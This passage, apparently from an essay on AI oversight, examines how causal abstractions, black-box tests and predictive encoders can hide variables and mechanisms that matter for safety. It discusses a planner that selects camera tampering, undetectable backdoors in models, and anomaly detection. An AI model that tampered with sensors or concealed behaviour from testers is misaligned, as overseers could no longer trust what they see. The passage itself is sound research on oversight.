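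*Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues, 2017) had introduced the condition for models that involve chance, where the two sides are probability distributions. It also requires $\omega$ to respect the order in which interventions build on each other. If someone can remove one light bulb and then a second, the summary of the second step must not contradict the summary of the first. Beckers and Halpern (2019) followed with a series of increasingly strict definitions, which *Causal Abstraction in Model Interpretability* (2024) surveys. In one of them, constructive abstraction, each summary variable is computed from a separate cluster of detailed variables.

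Averages show how demanding the condition is. Rubenstein and colleagues prove that in a linear system, the average of the causes and the average of the effects form an exact abstraction if every cause has the same total effect. Suppose two radiators heat two rooms. Each kilowatt from radiator A warms the rooms by 3 and 1 degrees, and each kilowatt from radiator B warms them by 2 and 2. Both raise the average temperature by 2 degrees per kilowatt, so the total power is enough to predict it. If B warmed the rooms by 2 and 0 instead, it would raise the average by only 1 degree per kilowatt, and predicting the average temperature would require knowing how much power each radiator used.

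Even an exact abstraction can hide a danger, because the exactness condition covers only the variables that the summary keeps. An average temperature, for example, doesn't show whether one room is too hot. Rubenstein and colleagues also prove that a modeller can drop any group of variables that has no effect on the rest and still have an exact abstraction. In the system for which no safety certificate exists, a model of $x_1$ alone is exact for every intervention on $x_1$ or the input, although it leaves out the variable that makes the system unsafe. Before relying on an abstraction, an overseer therefore has to check that its variables include the harm in question.

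### Total cholesterol

Spirtes and Scheines (2004), in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, give a case where the harm is in the summary and the summary still misleads. Blood carries two main kinds of cholesterol, LDL, which promotes heart disease, and HDL, which protects against it. Suppose researchers know only the total. The risks below are invented numbers from their example:

| HDL | LDL | Total | Risk of heart disease |
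|---|---|---|---|
| low | low | low | 0.4 |
| high | low | medium | 0.1 |
| low | high | medium | 0.8 |
| high | high | high | 0.3 |

Suppose a patient has low LDL and low HDL. One drug raises the patient's total cholesterol to medium by raising LDL, and the risk of heart disease doubles to 0.8. Another drug raises the total by the same amount by raising HDL, and the risk falls to 0.1. Raising total cholesterol to medium therefore has no single effect on heart disease, so no model that contains only these two variables can satisfy the commuting condition.

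Passive records don't help much. In the example, 20 per cent of people have high HDL and 40 per cent have high LDL, independently of each other. About 73 per cent of people with a medium total therefore have high LDL, and a researcher would find a risk of 0.61 among people with a medium total. That figure is correct for a person picked at random from the group, but it is wrong for either drug.

A randomised trial can mislead too. If every patient in it takes the HDL drug, the trial will show that raising total cholesterol cuts the risk, and Spirtes and Scheines note that nothing in the results would reveal that they depend on how the drug raised the total. According to Rubenstein and colleagues, this happened in practice when diet trials that changed total cholesterol came to opposite conclusions about heart disease. The problem became visible only after a second trial used a different diet.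 An overseer who tests a system through a summary can likewise look for this problem by producing the same summary value in several different ways.

There may also be a statistical remedy. Suppose HDL causes a second disease and LDL a third. Casini, Moneta and Capasso (2021), in *Variable Definition and Independent Components*, show that standard search methods, which use patterns of independence in the data, then wrongly identify the two diseases as causes of total cholesterol. The independence patterns alone cannot reveal the mistake. Casini and colleagues instead split the data into independent sources of variation. Unlike an ordinary variable, total cholesterol has no source of its own, only those it shares with the two diseases, and this identifies it as a mixture. The method requires data that do not follow a bell curve and that include both diseases.

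### The abstract invariance condition

Xia and Bareinboim (2025), in *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations*, name the rule that total cholesterol breaks. The *abstract invariance condition* requires that two detailed values share a summary only if they have the same downstream effects. In simplified notation, let $f(x,u)$ be what follows from a state $x$ under background conditions $u$. Then for every $u$,

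$$\tau(x) = \tau(x') \quad\text{implies}\quad \tau\bigl(f(x,u)\bigr) = \tau\bigl(f(x',u)\bigr).$$

So all the states in a fibre must lead to the same later summaries. Whether they do depends on how the world works, so it can't be determined from the encoder alone. An earlier paper, *Neural Causal Abstractions* (Xia and Bareinboim, 2024), uses calories as an example. Nine grams of carbohydrate and four grams of fat each contain 36 calories, but whether they are interchangeable in a study of body weight depends on human metabolism.

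People who use abstractions generally assume the condition holds and can seldom check it, because they don't know the true mechanisms. Xia and Bareinboim expect it to fail often when people compress data without considering the condition, so in their 2025 paper they work out what a summary can still support when it fails.

In one example, two companies sell the same three insurance plans. Plans 1 and 2 are cheap and plan 3 is expensive. A claim succeeds with probability 0.9 under plans 1 and 3 but only 0.1 under plan 2. An analyst who records plans only as "cheap" or "expensive" therefore merges the best plan with the worst. The proposal is to treat "give this customer a cheap plan" as a lottery over the cheap plans, weighted by how often each company sells them. Plan 1 makes up four in five of the first company's cheap-plan sales, so a claim under one of its cheap plans succeeds with probability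 $0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.74$. The second company has the opposite mix, so its probability is 0.26.

Under this reading the summary gives consistent answers, but the causal diagram needs an extra arrow from the company to the claim. In the detailed model, the company affects the claim only through the plan. When the summary describes the plan only as "cheap", the company also affects the claim directly, because it carries information about which cheap plan the customer has. Xia and Bareinboim tested this on images of coloured digits, summarised only as light or dark. A model with the extra arrow became more accurate as the data grew, but a model without it never learned the right answer.

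In *The Causal Information Bottleneck and Optimal Causal Variable Abstractions*, Simoes, Dastani and van Ommen (2024) also treat an intervention on a summary as a weighted average, but in practice they choose to weight all the underlying states equally. With equal weights, a cheap plan would succeed half the time at either company. A customer can't tell from either weighting whether the plan on offer is the one that pays. An overseer can use a lossy summary to predict the average outcome if the usual mix of plans continues, but gets no warning if a company quietly stops selling plan 1.

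### Effects that cancel

A causal pathway can also be invisible when nobody has merged anything, because a second pathway offsets it. Let $X$ affect $Y$ directly and also through a third variable $M$:

$$M = X + N, \qquad Y = 2X - 2M + E,$$

where $N$ and $E$ are independent noise. Raising $X$ by 1 raises $Y$ by 2 directly. It also raises $M$ by 1, which lowers $Y$ by 2. Substituting the first equation into the second gives $Y = -2N + E$, and $X$ has disappeared. A tester who can set only $X$ and see only $Y$ will find no effect, however many values they try.

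If the tester can also hold $M$ at a fixed value, each unit of $X$ adds 2 to $Y$, which reveals the direct route. Even a passive observer could find this route from a record of all three variables, by comparing cases with the same $M$ and different $X$. This works only because $M$ has noise of its own. Without that noise, $M$ would always equal $X$ and there would be no such cases.

For control, the trouble starts when $M$ stops responding to $X$. Suppose $M$ is a relief valve that opens as $X$ rises, and it jams. An operator who has learned from experience that $X$ is harmless raises it by 3, and $Y$ rises by 6. Rubenstein and colleagues prove that in a model without feedback loops, a modeller can leave out any variable on which nobody intervenes and still have an exact abstraction. So a model with only $X$ and $Y$, in which $X$ has no effect on $Y$, is exact for every intervention on $X$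 alone. They add that their abstractions would stop being exact if the set of interventions grew. The jam is an unplanned intervention on $M$, which the two-variable model leaves out.

An encoder trained to predict $Y$ from $X$ can make the same mistake, since discarding $X$ costs it nothing in training.

### The thermostat

Heating systems produce this kind of cancellation on purpose. Imagine a house that settles at the outdoor temperature plus whatever the furnace adds. A controller reads a thermometer outside and sets the furnace to make up the difference to 20 °C. The last column gives the room temperature if the furnace sticks at 15 degrees of heating:

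| Outdoors (°C) | Furnace adds | Room, controller working | Room, furnace stuck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15 | 20 | 20 |
| 0 | 20 | 20 | 15 |
| −5 | 25 | 20 | 10 |
| −10 | 30 | 20 | 5 |

Cold weather chills the room directly and warms it through the furnace, and the two effects cancel. Someone who logged only the furnace's output and the room's temperature would see the output double while the room stayed at 20 °C, and might conclude that the furnace has no effect on temperature. The more steadily the controller holds the temperature, the more convincing this wrong conclusion becomes. A tester who could change only the weather would also find no effect on the room, but one who could set the furnace by hand would need only one trial to see that it heats the room.

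Most household thermostats read the room temperature instead. They can respond only after the room has begun to cool, so a log with frequent enough readings would show small dips followed by recoveries, though hourly averages might not show them.

### How rare is exact cancellation?

A serious objection to all this is that it relies on the pathway through $M$ having a strength of exactly $-2$ in the equations above. At $-1.9$ or $-2.1$, a test on $X$ would show an effect. If such strengths are drawn at random from a continuous range, the probability of getting exactly $-2$ is zero. Researchers who infer causes from data usually rule out such cases by assuming *faithfulness*, which means that every independence in the data follows from the causal diagram and not from a numerical coincidence. Spirtes and Scheines justify this assumption partly on the grounds that violations have zero probability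 for many families of models.

*Visual Causal Feature Learning* (Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt, 2014) extends the argument to encoders. It groups images that influence some behaviour, such as whether a neuron fires, in two ways. Two images are in the same predictive class if the behaviour is equally likely after either one in passive records. They are in the same causal class if the behaviour is equally likely when an experimenter shows the observer either one.

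The predictive and causal classes can differ because a hidden factor may influence both the image and the behaviour. In one example, a horizontal bar in the image makes the behaviour more likely. A vertical bar has no effect on the behaviour, but a hidden factor produces vertical bars and independently makes the behaviour more likely. The predictive classes therefore depend on both bars, and the causal classes only on the horizontal one.

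The *causal coarsening theorem* states that for almost all probability distributions, every causal class is made up of whole predictive classes, so two images with different effects also differ in what they predict. Two images with different effects can predict the same thing only if the parameters of the distribution satisfy a polynomial equation that does not hold in general. The solutions of such an equation have zero volume among all possible parameters, just as a curve drawn on a sheet of paper has zero area. There are finitely many pairs of images, so the exceptions together also have zero volume. *Causal Feature Learning in the Social Sciences* (2025) extends the theorem to continuous variables by sorting their values into bins.

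If the theorem applies, an encoder that merges only inputs with identical predictions will not merge inputs with different effects. It may keep features that are not causes, such as the vertical bar, but it will not hide a cause. The theorem also reduces the number of experiments needed, since one test per predictive class is enough to label every image in it. But when Chalupka and colleagues trained a network on labels obtained this way and used it to edit images to switch the behaviour on or off, almost 40 per cent of the edits failed. Twenty rounds of further experiments reduced the failures to about 6 per cent.

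### Systems that nobody drew at random

A controller's settings are not drawn at random. An engineer adjusts them until the correction cancels the disturbance, and evolution has done much the same for body temperature. The heated house is an exception to the coarsening theorem. Every furnace setting predicts a room at 20 °C, so all the settings are in one predictive class, but each would have a different effect if someone chose it by hand. Although this controller has zero probability among all conceivable controllers, people buy it because it keeps the room at 20 °C.

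Good summaries have zero probability in the same sense as exact cancellation. Spirtes and Scheines change their cholesterol example so that the two ways of reaching a medium total carry the same risk, 0.3, which makes the total a sound summary for predicting heart disease. They point out that this equality violates faithfulness, and they loosen the principle to allow for it. Dismissing exact cancellation as infinitely unlikely would mean dismissing exact abstraction too, even though temperature is a useful summary of a gas.

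A defender of faithfulness could point out that no real controller is perfect, but the log can mislead even when the controller is imperfect. Suppose ours makes up only 95 per cent of the difference, so that the room is at $19 + 0.05 \times$ the outdoor temperature. The cancellation is no longer exact, and the theorem holds again because each furnace setting now predicts a slightly different room temperature. If we set the furnace by hand on the same day, two settings 10 degrees apart would produce room temperatures 10 degrees apart. In the log, the room temperatures for those two settings differ by only about half a degree, and the stronger setting goes with the colder room, because the furnace works hardest on the coldest days. An encoder that predicts the room temperature to the nearest degree would usually merge the two settings, and an observer who trusted the log would get the direction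 of the effect wrong.

The theorem guarantees that a difference exists, but the difference may be too small to detect. An effect one-twentieth the size takes roughly 400 times as many observations to detect against the same noise. Compression makes detection harder because an encoder with limited capacity first discards the distinctions least useful for prediction. In a well-regulated system, the settings that matter most for control can be among the least useful for prediction.

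I would not put equal weight on the two sides in every case.

 

The coarsening theorem gives good reason to expect that an accurate predictive encoder has kept the causes when data are plentiful and nobody has tuned the system. But if a controller, a market or natural selection has been pushing some outcome towards a target, that expectation fails for the variables doing the pushing, and the encoder conceals them systematically.

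Changing the training objective helps only if the right data exist. Simoes and colleagues propose an encoder that compresses its input while preserving the input's control over the outcome, rather than its power to predict it. For the house with the perfect controller, the standard predictive objective would discard the furnace setting and theirs would keep it. But their method requires estimates of the effects of interventions, either from experiments or from records adjusted for common causes such as the weather. Adjustment is impossible with the perfect controller because each outdoor temperature occurs with only one furnace setting, so the records contain no outcomes for different settings at the same temperature.

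The records become informative when the controller reaches its limit. If the furnace can add at most 25 degrees, the room falls to 15 °C when it is −10 °C outside. If the log includes the outdoor temperature, an observer can see that a further 5-degree drop outside now lowers the room temperature by 5 degrees, and can infer that the furnace had been making up the loss on milder days. But the house is already cold by then, and someone would have to set the furnace by hand to find out earlier.

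## What tests with chosen inputs can reveal in principle

Setting the furnace by hand for one trial would correct a mistaken conclusion drawn from years of records. Suppose the overseer may choose every input to a system, in any order, until the budget runs out. In *Gedanken-experiments on Sequential Machines* (1956), E. F. Moore asked what such an experimenter can learn about a sealed machine with finitely many internal states. The machine's current state, which is its only memory, and the next input together determine the output and the next state.

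Moore proved an encouraging theorem about machines whose wiring diagram the experimenter already knows. If any sequence of inputs can tell two of the machine's $n$ states apart, then some sequence of at most $n-1$ inputs can. We can show this by grouping together states that no single input can tell apart, then trying sequences of two inputs, then three, and so on, splitting a group whenever the longer sequences reveal a difference within it. If one round splits nothing, later rounds won't either, because a longer sequence can separate two states only by first moving them to a pair that a shorter sequence separates. The first round gives at least two groups if any states can be told apart, and each later round that splits a group adds at least one more. Since $n$ states can form at most $n$ groups, the splitting is finished by the round that uses sequences of $n-1$ inputs.

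The theorem concerns one pair of states at a time. But an input can send two different starting states to the same state, after which no later input can tell them apart. Yannakakis's *Testing, Optimization, and Games* gives a machine in which no two states are equivalent, yet no testing strategy can determine the starting state, even if the tester has the machine's full diagram.

### Machines of unknown size

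Tests reveal less if the tester has no diagram. A lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare describes a box with two buttons, 0 and 1, and a light. After pressing the buttons in many orders for an hour, the experimenter has found that 1 turns the light on and 0 turns it off. A machine with two states would behave this way, but so would a larger machine that does something else after four presses of 1 in a row, if the experimenter never tried that sequence.

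Moore's second theorem generalizes this to any machine and any finite experiment on it. There are always other machines that would have given the same results in that experiment but would give different results in some other one. The table of states and transitions that the experimenter has worked out may therefore describe the whole machine or only part of a larger one. *Bell's Theorem from Moore's Theorem* (Fields, 2012) concludes that experiments can establish a lower bound on a system's number of states but never an upper bound, which an overseer needs to rule out a hidden pathway.

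### The combination lock

Even if the tester knows how many states there are, the search can be infeasible. For example, a lock with a ten-digit keypad might move one state forward after each correct digit, return to the start after a wrong one, and open only in the last state. All wrong codes produce the same output, so a failed attempt rules out only that code. Yannakakis credits Moore with the count of $d^{\,n-1}$ possible combinations for a lock with $d$ possible inputs and $n$ states.

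| Digits in the code | States | Possible codes | Time at one code per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 1,000 | 17 minutes |
| 6 | 7 | 1 million | 12 days |
| 9 | 10 | 1 billion | 32 years |
| 12 | 13 | 1 trillion | 32,000 years |

White-box access helps a great deal here because the machine itself is small. A complete wiring table for the 13-state lock has 130 entries, and anyone who can read it can work out the code within minutes.

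Most machines are much easier than this. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Automata, experiments with* notes that experimenters can decipher a large share of automata despite the negative theorems. Yannakakis reports that for almost all designs, a test only slightly longer than the wiring table is enough to check a copy with no more states than the design. But "almost all" refers to machines drawn at random, and locks, like the furnace controller, are designed deliberately.

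### What a known bound on size buys

If the tester can reset the box and knows that it has at most $K$ states, a finite number of tests is enough to determine its behavior. Any alternative description also has at most $K$ states, so the two together form one machine with at most $2K$ states. By Moore's first theorem, if they differ, they differ within $2K-1$ inputs. For a two-button box with at most 5 states, the tester has to try all 512 sequences of nine presses. For 20 states, there are about 550 billion sequences of 39 presses. A device with 20 bits of memory can have a million states, so a bound calculated from memory size is rarely useful for exhaustive testing.

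Having a design to check against helps more. If the design has $n$ states and $d$ possible inputs, and the real machine has no more states than the design and resets reliably, the length of a sufficient test grows only as $dn^3$, according to Yannakakis. Each extra state the real machine might have multiplies that length by $d$, so with a ten-digit keypad, six possible extra states make the test a million times longer.

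Resets make testing tidier, but they can also keep a tester from finding a hidden state. *Using a Minimal Number of Resets when Testing from a Finite State Machine* notes that resets split a long test into shorter ones, which may reduce the chance of finding faults that involve extra states. A tester who resets the light after every three presses will never see what four presses do. Similarly, a tester who starts a new conversation for every question to a chatbot will never see behavior that depends on earlier questions.

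In 1987, Dana Angluin found a way to learn a machine without exhaustive search by letting the learner ask a second kind of question. *Exactly Learning Regular Languages with Membership and Equivalence Queries* (Worrell, 2017) describes both kinds. A membership query is an ordinary black-box test of one input sequence. In an equivalence query, the learner proposes a complete description of the machine, and a teacher either confirms it or supplies a sequence on which the description is wrong.

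Suppose the light goes out on the fourth press of 1. The learner proposes the two-state description, and the teacher replies with the counterexample 1111. The learner had treated "one press" and "three presses" as the same state because the light is on after both. But one more press turns the light off only after three presses, so the learner has to split the state. The learner's description is in effect an encoder of histories, and each counterexample splits a fibre that held histories with different futures. Each counterexample adds at least one state, so learning a machine with $n$ states takes fewer than $n$ counterexamples, and the number of tests grows only polynomially.

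On the lock, the learner would first guess that it never opens, and the teacher would correct this by giving it the code. The hard part is finding the code, which the teacher does, and an overseer facing an unknown machine has no teacher. Yannakakis describes a substitute called black-box checking, which alternates between learning a model, checking whether the model has the required property, and testing whether the real box matches the model. The last step needs a bound on the number of extra states, and the amount of testing again grows by a factor of $d$ for each extra state.

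### Random tests

A cheaper substitute for the teacher is to test on random inputs and accept some risk of a miss. If a behaviour occurs on a fraction $p$ of inputs, the probability that it escapes $n$ independent random tests is

$$(1-p)^n \approx e^{-pn}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of tests, not states. Suppose $p$ is one in a million. After one million tests, there is a 37 per cent chance that the behaviour has never appeared. After three million, the chance is 5 per cent. Conversely, $n$ tests without a failure give 95 per cent confidence that $p$ is below about $3/n$. That may not be reassuring, because a system that handles 100 million inputs a day would show a one-in-a-million behaviour about 100 times a day.

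The code of the six-digit lock is a one-in-a-million input of this kind. Trying every code once is certain to find it within a million tries, whereas a million random codes miss it 37 per cent of the time because many of them repeat. Most real systems have too many possible inputs to try them all.

The formula also assumes that the tests resemble later use. If they leave out the conditions that cause the failure, $p$ is zero during testing, and running more of them will not reveal the failure. Auditors who query a clinical model only with typical patients face the same limit.

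A tester who knows a system's structure can find pathways that random tests would almost certainly miss. A circuit that adds two 64-bit binary numbers has a causal pathway from the lowest bit to the highest, because a carry can pass through every place in between. Flipping the lowest bit of one number changes the highest bit of the sum for only about one pair of numbers in nine quintillion, so random tests will almost certainly miss the pathway. Someone who knows how addition works can expose it with two tests, by adding first 0 and then 1 to a number that has ones in every place except the highest. This approach fails if the structure is concealed well enough. Cryptographic results show that, under standard assumptions, some models can be altered so that no efficient set of queries distinguishes them from clean ones.

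### When the function is known and the mechanism is not

In each of these cases, an untried input would have exposed the difference. Even an overseer who knows the response to every input may not know how the system produces those responses.

Suppose two boiler alarms ring exactly when the pressure is high. One has a single relay on the pressure gauge. The other has two relays, one for high pressure with low water and one for high pressure with normal water. An inspector who tries all four possible pairs of readings gets the same results from both alarms, and so cannot tell which wiring each one has. This does no harm as long as the alarms stay as they are. The MIT lecture similarly describes two machines, one with two states and one with five, that respond identically to every input sequence, so an engineer can use either in place of the other.

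The mechanism matters once someone changes a part. If the low-water relay burns out, the second alarm stays silent when the water is low and the pressure is high. The first alarm has no such relay, so this failure can't affect it. Fields gives the physical example of a Geiger counter fixed in one place, which can't distinguish uniform background radiation from a single source that produces the same count. If someone moves the source, the count changes.

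Hidden memory can make the four tests incomplete. Suppose an alarm contains a counter that disables it after a thousand rings. Its response depends on the whole history of readings, so an inspector who tries each reading once has covered every input only if the alarm has no memory. A longer test could find the counter by trying more of the possible histories. But a longer test won't help if the danger never appears in the outputs, as with the hidden unstable modes of a linear system.

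Two models that agree on every input can behave differently after further training. Suppose the output is $y = x + ab\,z$, where $a$ and $b$ are learned weights. One model has $a = b = 0$ and the other has $a = 0$ and $b = 10$. In both, $y = x$ whatever the value of $z$, so no black-box test distinguishes them. Suppose each is then trained on one more example, with $x = 0$, $z = 1$ and a correct answer of 1. Gradient descent, the standard training method, changes each weight in proportion to how much a small change in it would reduce the error. In the first model, changing either weight alone has no effect on the output, so both weights stay at zero. In the second, changing $a$ does affect the output, so training moves $a$ away from zero and the output starts to depend on $z$.

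With both weights at zero, changing either one alone has no effect on the output, so further training changes neither and never connects $z$ to $y$. In the other model, a single training step of size 0.01 raises $a$ from 0 to 0.1, so the product $ab$ becomes 1 and the output becomes $x + z$. An inspector with white-box access would have seen before this step that $b$ was 10.

An overseer who has tested every input can therefore ignore a device's mechanism if the device is sealed and memoryless, nobody will repair or retrain it, and its outputs include everything that could do harm. Few learned systems meet all these conditions for long.

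### The Fermat test and the number 561

White-box access helped in each of these examples because the difference was easy to recognise once somebody looked. The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* asks whether such differences are always easy to recognise. It considers an AI system that predicts what cameras will show if someone carries out a plan. A plan may lead to a pleasing picture because it works or because it involves tampering with the cameras, and the prediction is the same either way. The question is whether some efficient calculation on the predictor's internals can always tell which mechanism is behind the prediction.

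The closest thing to a hard case comes from number theory. The Fermat test checks whether a number $n$ is prime. It picks a random $a$ below $n$, divides $a^n$ by $n$, and passes the number if the remainder is $a$. Every prime passes. For example, with $n = 7$ and $a = 2$, $2^7 = 128$ leaves remainder 2. Most other numbers fail after a few choices of $a$. With $n = 15$ and $a = 2$, $2^{15} = 32{,}768$ leaves remainder 8.

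The number 561 is $3 \times 11 \times 17$, and it passes the test for every $a$. By Fermat's little theorem, if a prime $p$ does not divide $a$, then $a^{p-1}$ leaves remainder 1 on division by $p$. For the three prime factors of 561, $p-1$ is 2, 10 and 16, and all three divide 560. Therefore, on division by each factor that does not divide $a$, $a^{560}$ leaves remainder 1 and $a^{561}$ leaves the same remainder as $a$. If the factor does divide $a$, both $a^{561}$ and $a$ leave remainder 0. So $a^{561} - a$ is a multiple of 3, 11 and 17, and therefore of 561.

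Numbers that do this without being prime are called Carmichael numbers. There are 168 primes below 1,000 and only one Carmichael number, so a random sample of numbers that pass would suggest that the test is sound. Choosing $a$ more cleverly doesn't help. One can look for factors of a number as small as 561, but that becomes impractical for numbers with hundreds of digits and no small factors.

The Rabin–Miller test improves on the Fermat test by using the intermediate steps of the calculation. A computer normally calculates $2^{561}$ by repeated squaring, which passes through $2^{140}$ and $2^{280}$. On division by 561, these leave remainders 67 and 1, so 67 is a square root of 1 in this arithmetic. For a prime, the only square roots of 1 are 1 and $-1$, so 561 is not prime. The Rabin–Miller test looks for such extra roots, and for any composite number it finds one, or some other failure,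 with reasonably high probability. The Fermat calculation already contained this evidence, but someone reading the intermediate values had to know to look for square roots of 1.

The Alignment Research Center therefore treats the example as evidence both for and against the claim that distinct mechanisms can always be told apart efficiently. Good primality tests exist, and the centre knew of no two clearly distinct mechanisms that lacked a known efficient test to separate them. But there is no obvious way to derive a better test from the Fermat test automatically, and mathematicians had the Fermat test long before they found the stronger ones in the 1970s. A claim about all mechanisms is also very strong, and it is hard to say what would refute it without a precise definition of "distinct". The essay puts the chance that some formal version is both true and strong enough to rule out camera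 tampering at about 20 per cent.

When a predictor can't tell tampering from success, the danger comes from searching for plans that pass, so the problem may be more than a missing skill that more training data would supply. The smallest number above 3 that is a multiple of 3 and passes the Fermat test for every $a$ is 561. Composite numbers that pass, called Carmichael numbers, are rare among numbers that pass, but requiring a multiple of 3 excludes every prime. A planner that searches for actions with good predicted pictures could similarly select tampering, particularly if real success is difficult.

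If some mechanisms can't be told apart efficiently, then studying the predictor's internals won't identify tampering. Training it to answer honestly won't either, because there is no efficient calculation for it to learn. The essay's main fallback is to protect the sensors so well that tampering is harder than doing the job, though it warns that safety would then depend on defenders keeping a physical advantage.

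### Later work on the question

No general answer has followed, but the Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* makes a more precise conjecture about a related matter. It concerns reversible circuits that turn $3n$ bits into $3n$ bits. A random shuffle would send about $2^n$ of the inputs that end in $n$ zeros to outputs that also end in $n$ zeros. With $n = 10$ that is about 1,000 inputs, and the probability that there are none is roughly 1 in $10^{445}$. The conjecture is that every circuit with no input of this kind has a reasonably short explanation that a fast checker accepts, while for 99 per cent of random circuits no explanation would satisfy the checker. The centre dropped an earlier version about circuits that always output 1, partly because a checker could verify that by sampling. Even if the conjecture is true, it would guarantee only that a surprising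 behaviour has an explanation, and would not provide a way to tell two explanations apart.

In 2025 the Alignment Research Center turned to a more concrete goal, which its *Competing with sampling* describes as outperforming random sampling at understanding a network's outputs. Suppose a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. Random tests of the whole system would need about $10^{18}$ trials. An overseer who knows the structure can estimate the probability of each condition separately, with about three million samples for each, according to *Competing with sampling*. This reduction depends on knowing that the conditions are independent, which is a fact about the mechanism.

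Telling mechanisms apart has become a lower priority for the Alignment Research Center. Its *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* lists a tool for judging whether outputs look good "for the right reasons" as an optional part of the plan. Others have tried to build such tools without first proving a theorem. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, researchers trained detectors on the internal features of language models to flag cases that differed substantially from the training environment. The detectors worked well on some tasks but not on others.

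## Experiments with encoders used for control

The proofs so far show that an encoder can drop a variable that a controller needs. Experiments are needed to find out whether ordinary training does this and how much worse the controller then performs. The cart-and-pole encoders described earlier repeatedly lost the cart's position, but they received the true state of a simulation as input. Most of the encoders below work from camera images, as an encoder on a robot would.

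### Three things an encoder can learn to predict

Many training objectives reward an encoder for keeping information about something else, such as the future or the agent's own actions. *Mutual information* measures how much learning one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

$$I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X \mid Y).$$

Here $H(X)$ is the uncertainty about $X$ in bits, and $H(X \mid Y)$ is what remains once $Y$ is known. If $X$ is equally likely to be 1, 2, 3 or 4, it has 2 bits of uncertainty. Learning whether $X$ is even leaves two possibilities, or 1 bit of uncertainty, so the mutual information is $2 - 1 = 1$ bit.

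Rakelly and colleagues compared three objectives of this kind. Write $Z_t$ for the representation at time $t$ and $A_t$ for the action taken then.

| Objective | What the encoder learns to support | Quantity to maximise |
|---|---|---|
| Forward | predicting the next representation from the current one and the action | $I(Z_{t+1}; Z_t, A_t)$ |
| State-only | predicting a later representation from the current one alone | $I(Z_{t+k}; Z_t)$ |
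| Inverse | working out the action from the representations before and after it | $I(A_t; Z_{t+k} \mid Z_t)$ |

They analysed the best case, with data that cover every state, perfect predictors and an encoder that fully maximises its objective. They proved that, under these conditions, the forward objective always gives a sufficient representation if the reward depends only on the state. The state-only and inverse objectives do not always give one, and more data or better training would not change that.

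The result for forward prediction does not apply to the world models that Toso and colleagues studied, which can predict perfectly while dropping every unstable mode. Those models minimise prediction error, which an encoder can reduce to zero by keeping only a small, predictable part of the world, whereas maximising mutual information also requires the encoder to keep as much predictable information as possible.

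### A merge that costs nothing in training

The counterexample for the state-only objective has four states. From $s_0$ or $s_3$ the agent moves to $s_1$ or $s_2$, and from either of those it moves back to $s_0$ or $s_3$. The reward is at $s_2$. Say action $a_0$ leads to $s_2$ from $s_0$ but to $s_1$ from $s_3$, and $a_1$ does the opposite. The training data come from an agent that chooses actions at random.

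If the encoder distinguishes all four states, the next state has 2 bits of uncertainty. Knowing the current state leaves two possibilities for the next one, so the state-only information is $2 - 1 = 1$ bit.

If the encoder merges $s_0$ and $s_3$ into one code, the next code is the merged code half the time and $s_1$ or $s_2$ a quarter of the time each, which gives 1.5 bits of uncertainty. After the merged code, $s_1$ and $s_2$ are equally likely, which leaves 1 bit. After $s_1$ or $s_2$, the merged code always follows, which leaves none. The average remaining uncertainty is 0.5 bits, so the information is $1.5 - 0.5 = 1$ bit, the same as before, and the encoder keeps its perfect score.

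| Representation | State-only | Forward | Inverse | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all four states | 1 bit | 2 bits | 1 bit | 1.0 |
| $s_0$ and $s_3$ merged | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits | 0.5 |

The agent needs opposite actions in $s_0$ and $s_3$ to reach the reward, but the encoder merges the two states into one code, so the agent cannot tell which action to take. Rakelly and colleagues computed a policy from the merged states by value iteration, a standard planning method, and the policy earned half the best possible return.

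The forward and inverse objectives would both have penalised this merge, but the inverse objective allows others. In another four-state example, an encoder merges two states that need different actions, yet every action can still be worked out from the codes before and after it. The return again falls from 1.0 to 0.5. Also requiring the encoder to predict the immediate reward makes no difference if that reward is the same in both merged states.

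### The fruit and the gripper

Rakelly and colleagues used a simple video game to test whether encoders trained in practice use this freedom. In the game, a paddle moves left or right to catch a falling fruit. They recorded 50,000 moves by a random player, trained an encoder on the images with each objective, and froze each encoder. They then trained agents to play from the encoders' outputs, with five random seeds per experiment.

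The encoder trained with the inverse objective did not reliably keep the fruit's position. The agent's actions move the paddle and have no effect on the fruit, so an encoder can identify the action without representing the fruit. Agents that used this encoder learned more slowly and ended with lower scores, and a decoder trained to locate the fruit from the representation made large errors. The researchers had encouraged the encoder to discard the fruit by penalising information that action prediction did not need. They point out that a self-driving car could have the same problem with traffic lights, since it has no control over their colour.

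In a variant of the game, the paddle has a gripper that must be open to catch the fruit. One action opens or closes it, so when the player acts at random, the gripper's current position doesn't help predict its next one. The encoder trained with the state-only objective didn't capture whether the gripper was open, even though this time there was no penalty on extra information. The decoder recovered the gripper's position with about the accuracy of guessing, and the best an agent could do was move under the fruit and open or close the gripper at random.

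Agents with the forward encoder played well in both versions. Adding ten randomly coloured circles to the background widened the gap between the good and bad encoders. Using an expert's data instead of the random player's did not recover the information about the fruit, which is what one would expect if the loss were systematic.

A further test shows that average error can mislead an auditor. Agents were trained to reproduce the values that the best policy assigns to each action. The average error was roughly the same for good and bad encoders, but the policies based on the bad ones played worse. The proposed explanation is that small errors in a few states can change which action looks best.

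### What later objectives guarantee

Predicting actions remains attractive because it lets an encoder ignore irrelevant details, such as a television behind a robot arm. In *Guaranteed Discovery of Control-Endogenous Latent States with Multi-Step Inverse Models*, Lamb, Islam and colleagues (2022) extended the inverse objective over several steps. Given the encodings of two observations several steps apart, a model must predict the first action taken between them. Among the encoders that allow this equally well, they choose the one with the fewest codes. They prove that, with unlimited data, this encoder recovers everything that the agent controls or that affects its control, and discards the rest. On a real robot arm with nine positions, a one-step inverse model merged three distant positions, while the multi-step model distinguished all nine.

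The proof assumes finitely many states, actions with predictable effects, and training data from an agent that explores widely and ignores the clutter. It also assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other within $D$ steps. As Lamb and colleagues note, this excludes irreversible changes, such as a robot breaking or getting permanently stuck, which are often the outcomes an overseer most wants to prevent. The representation is also sufficient only if the reward does not depend on what the encoder drops. The fruit falls the same way whatever the paddle does, so this objective could drop it too without violating the theorem.

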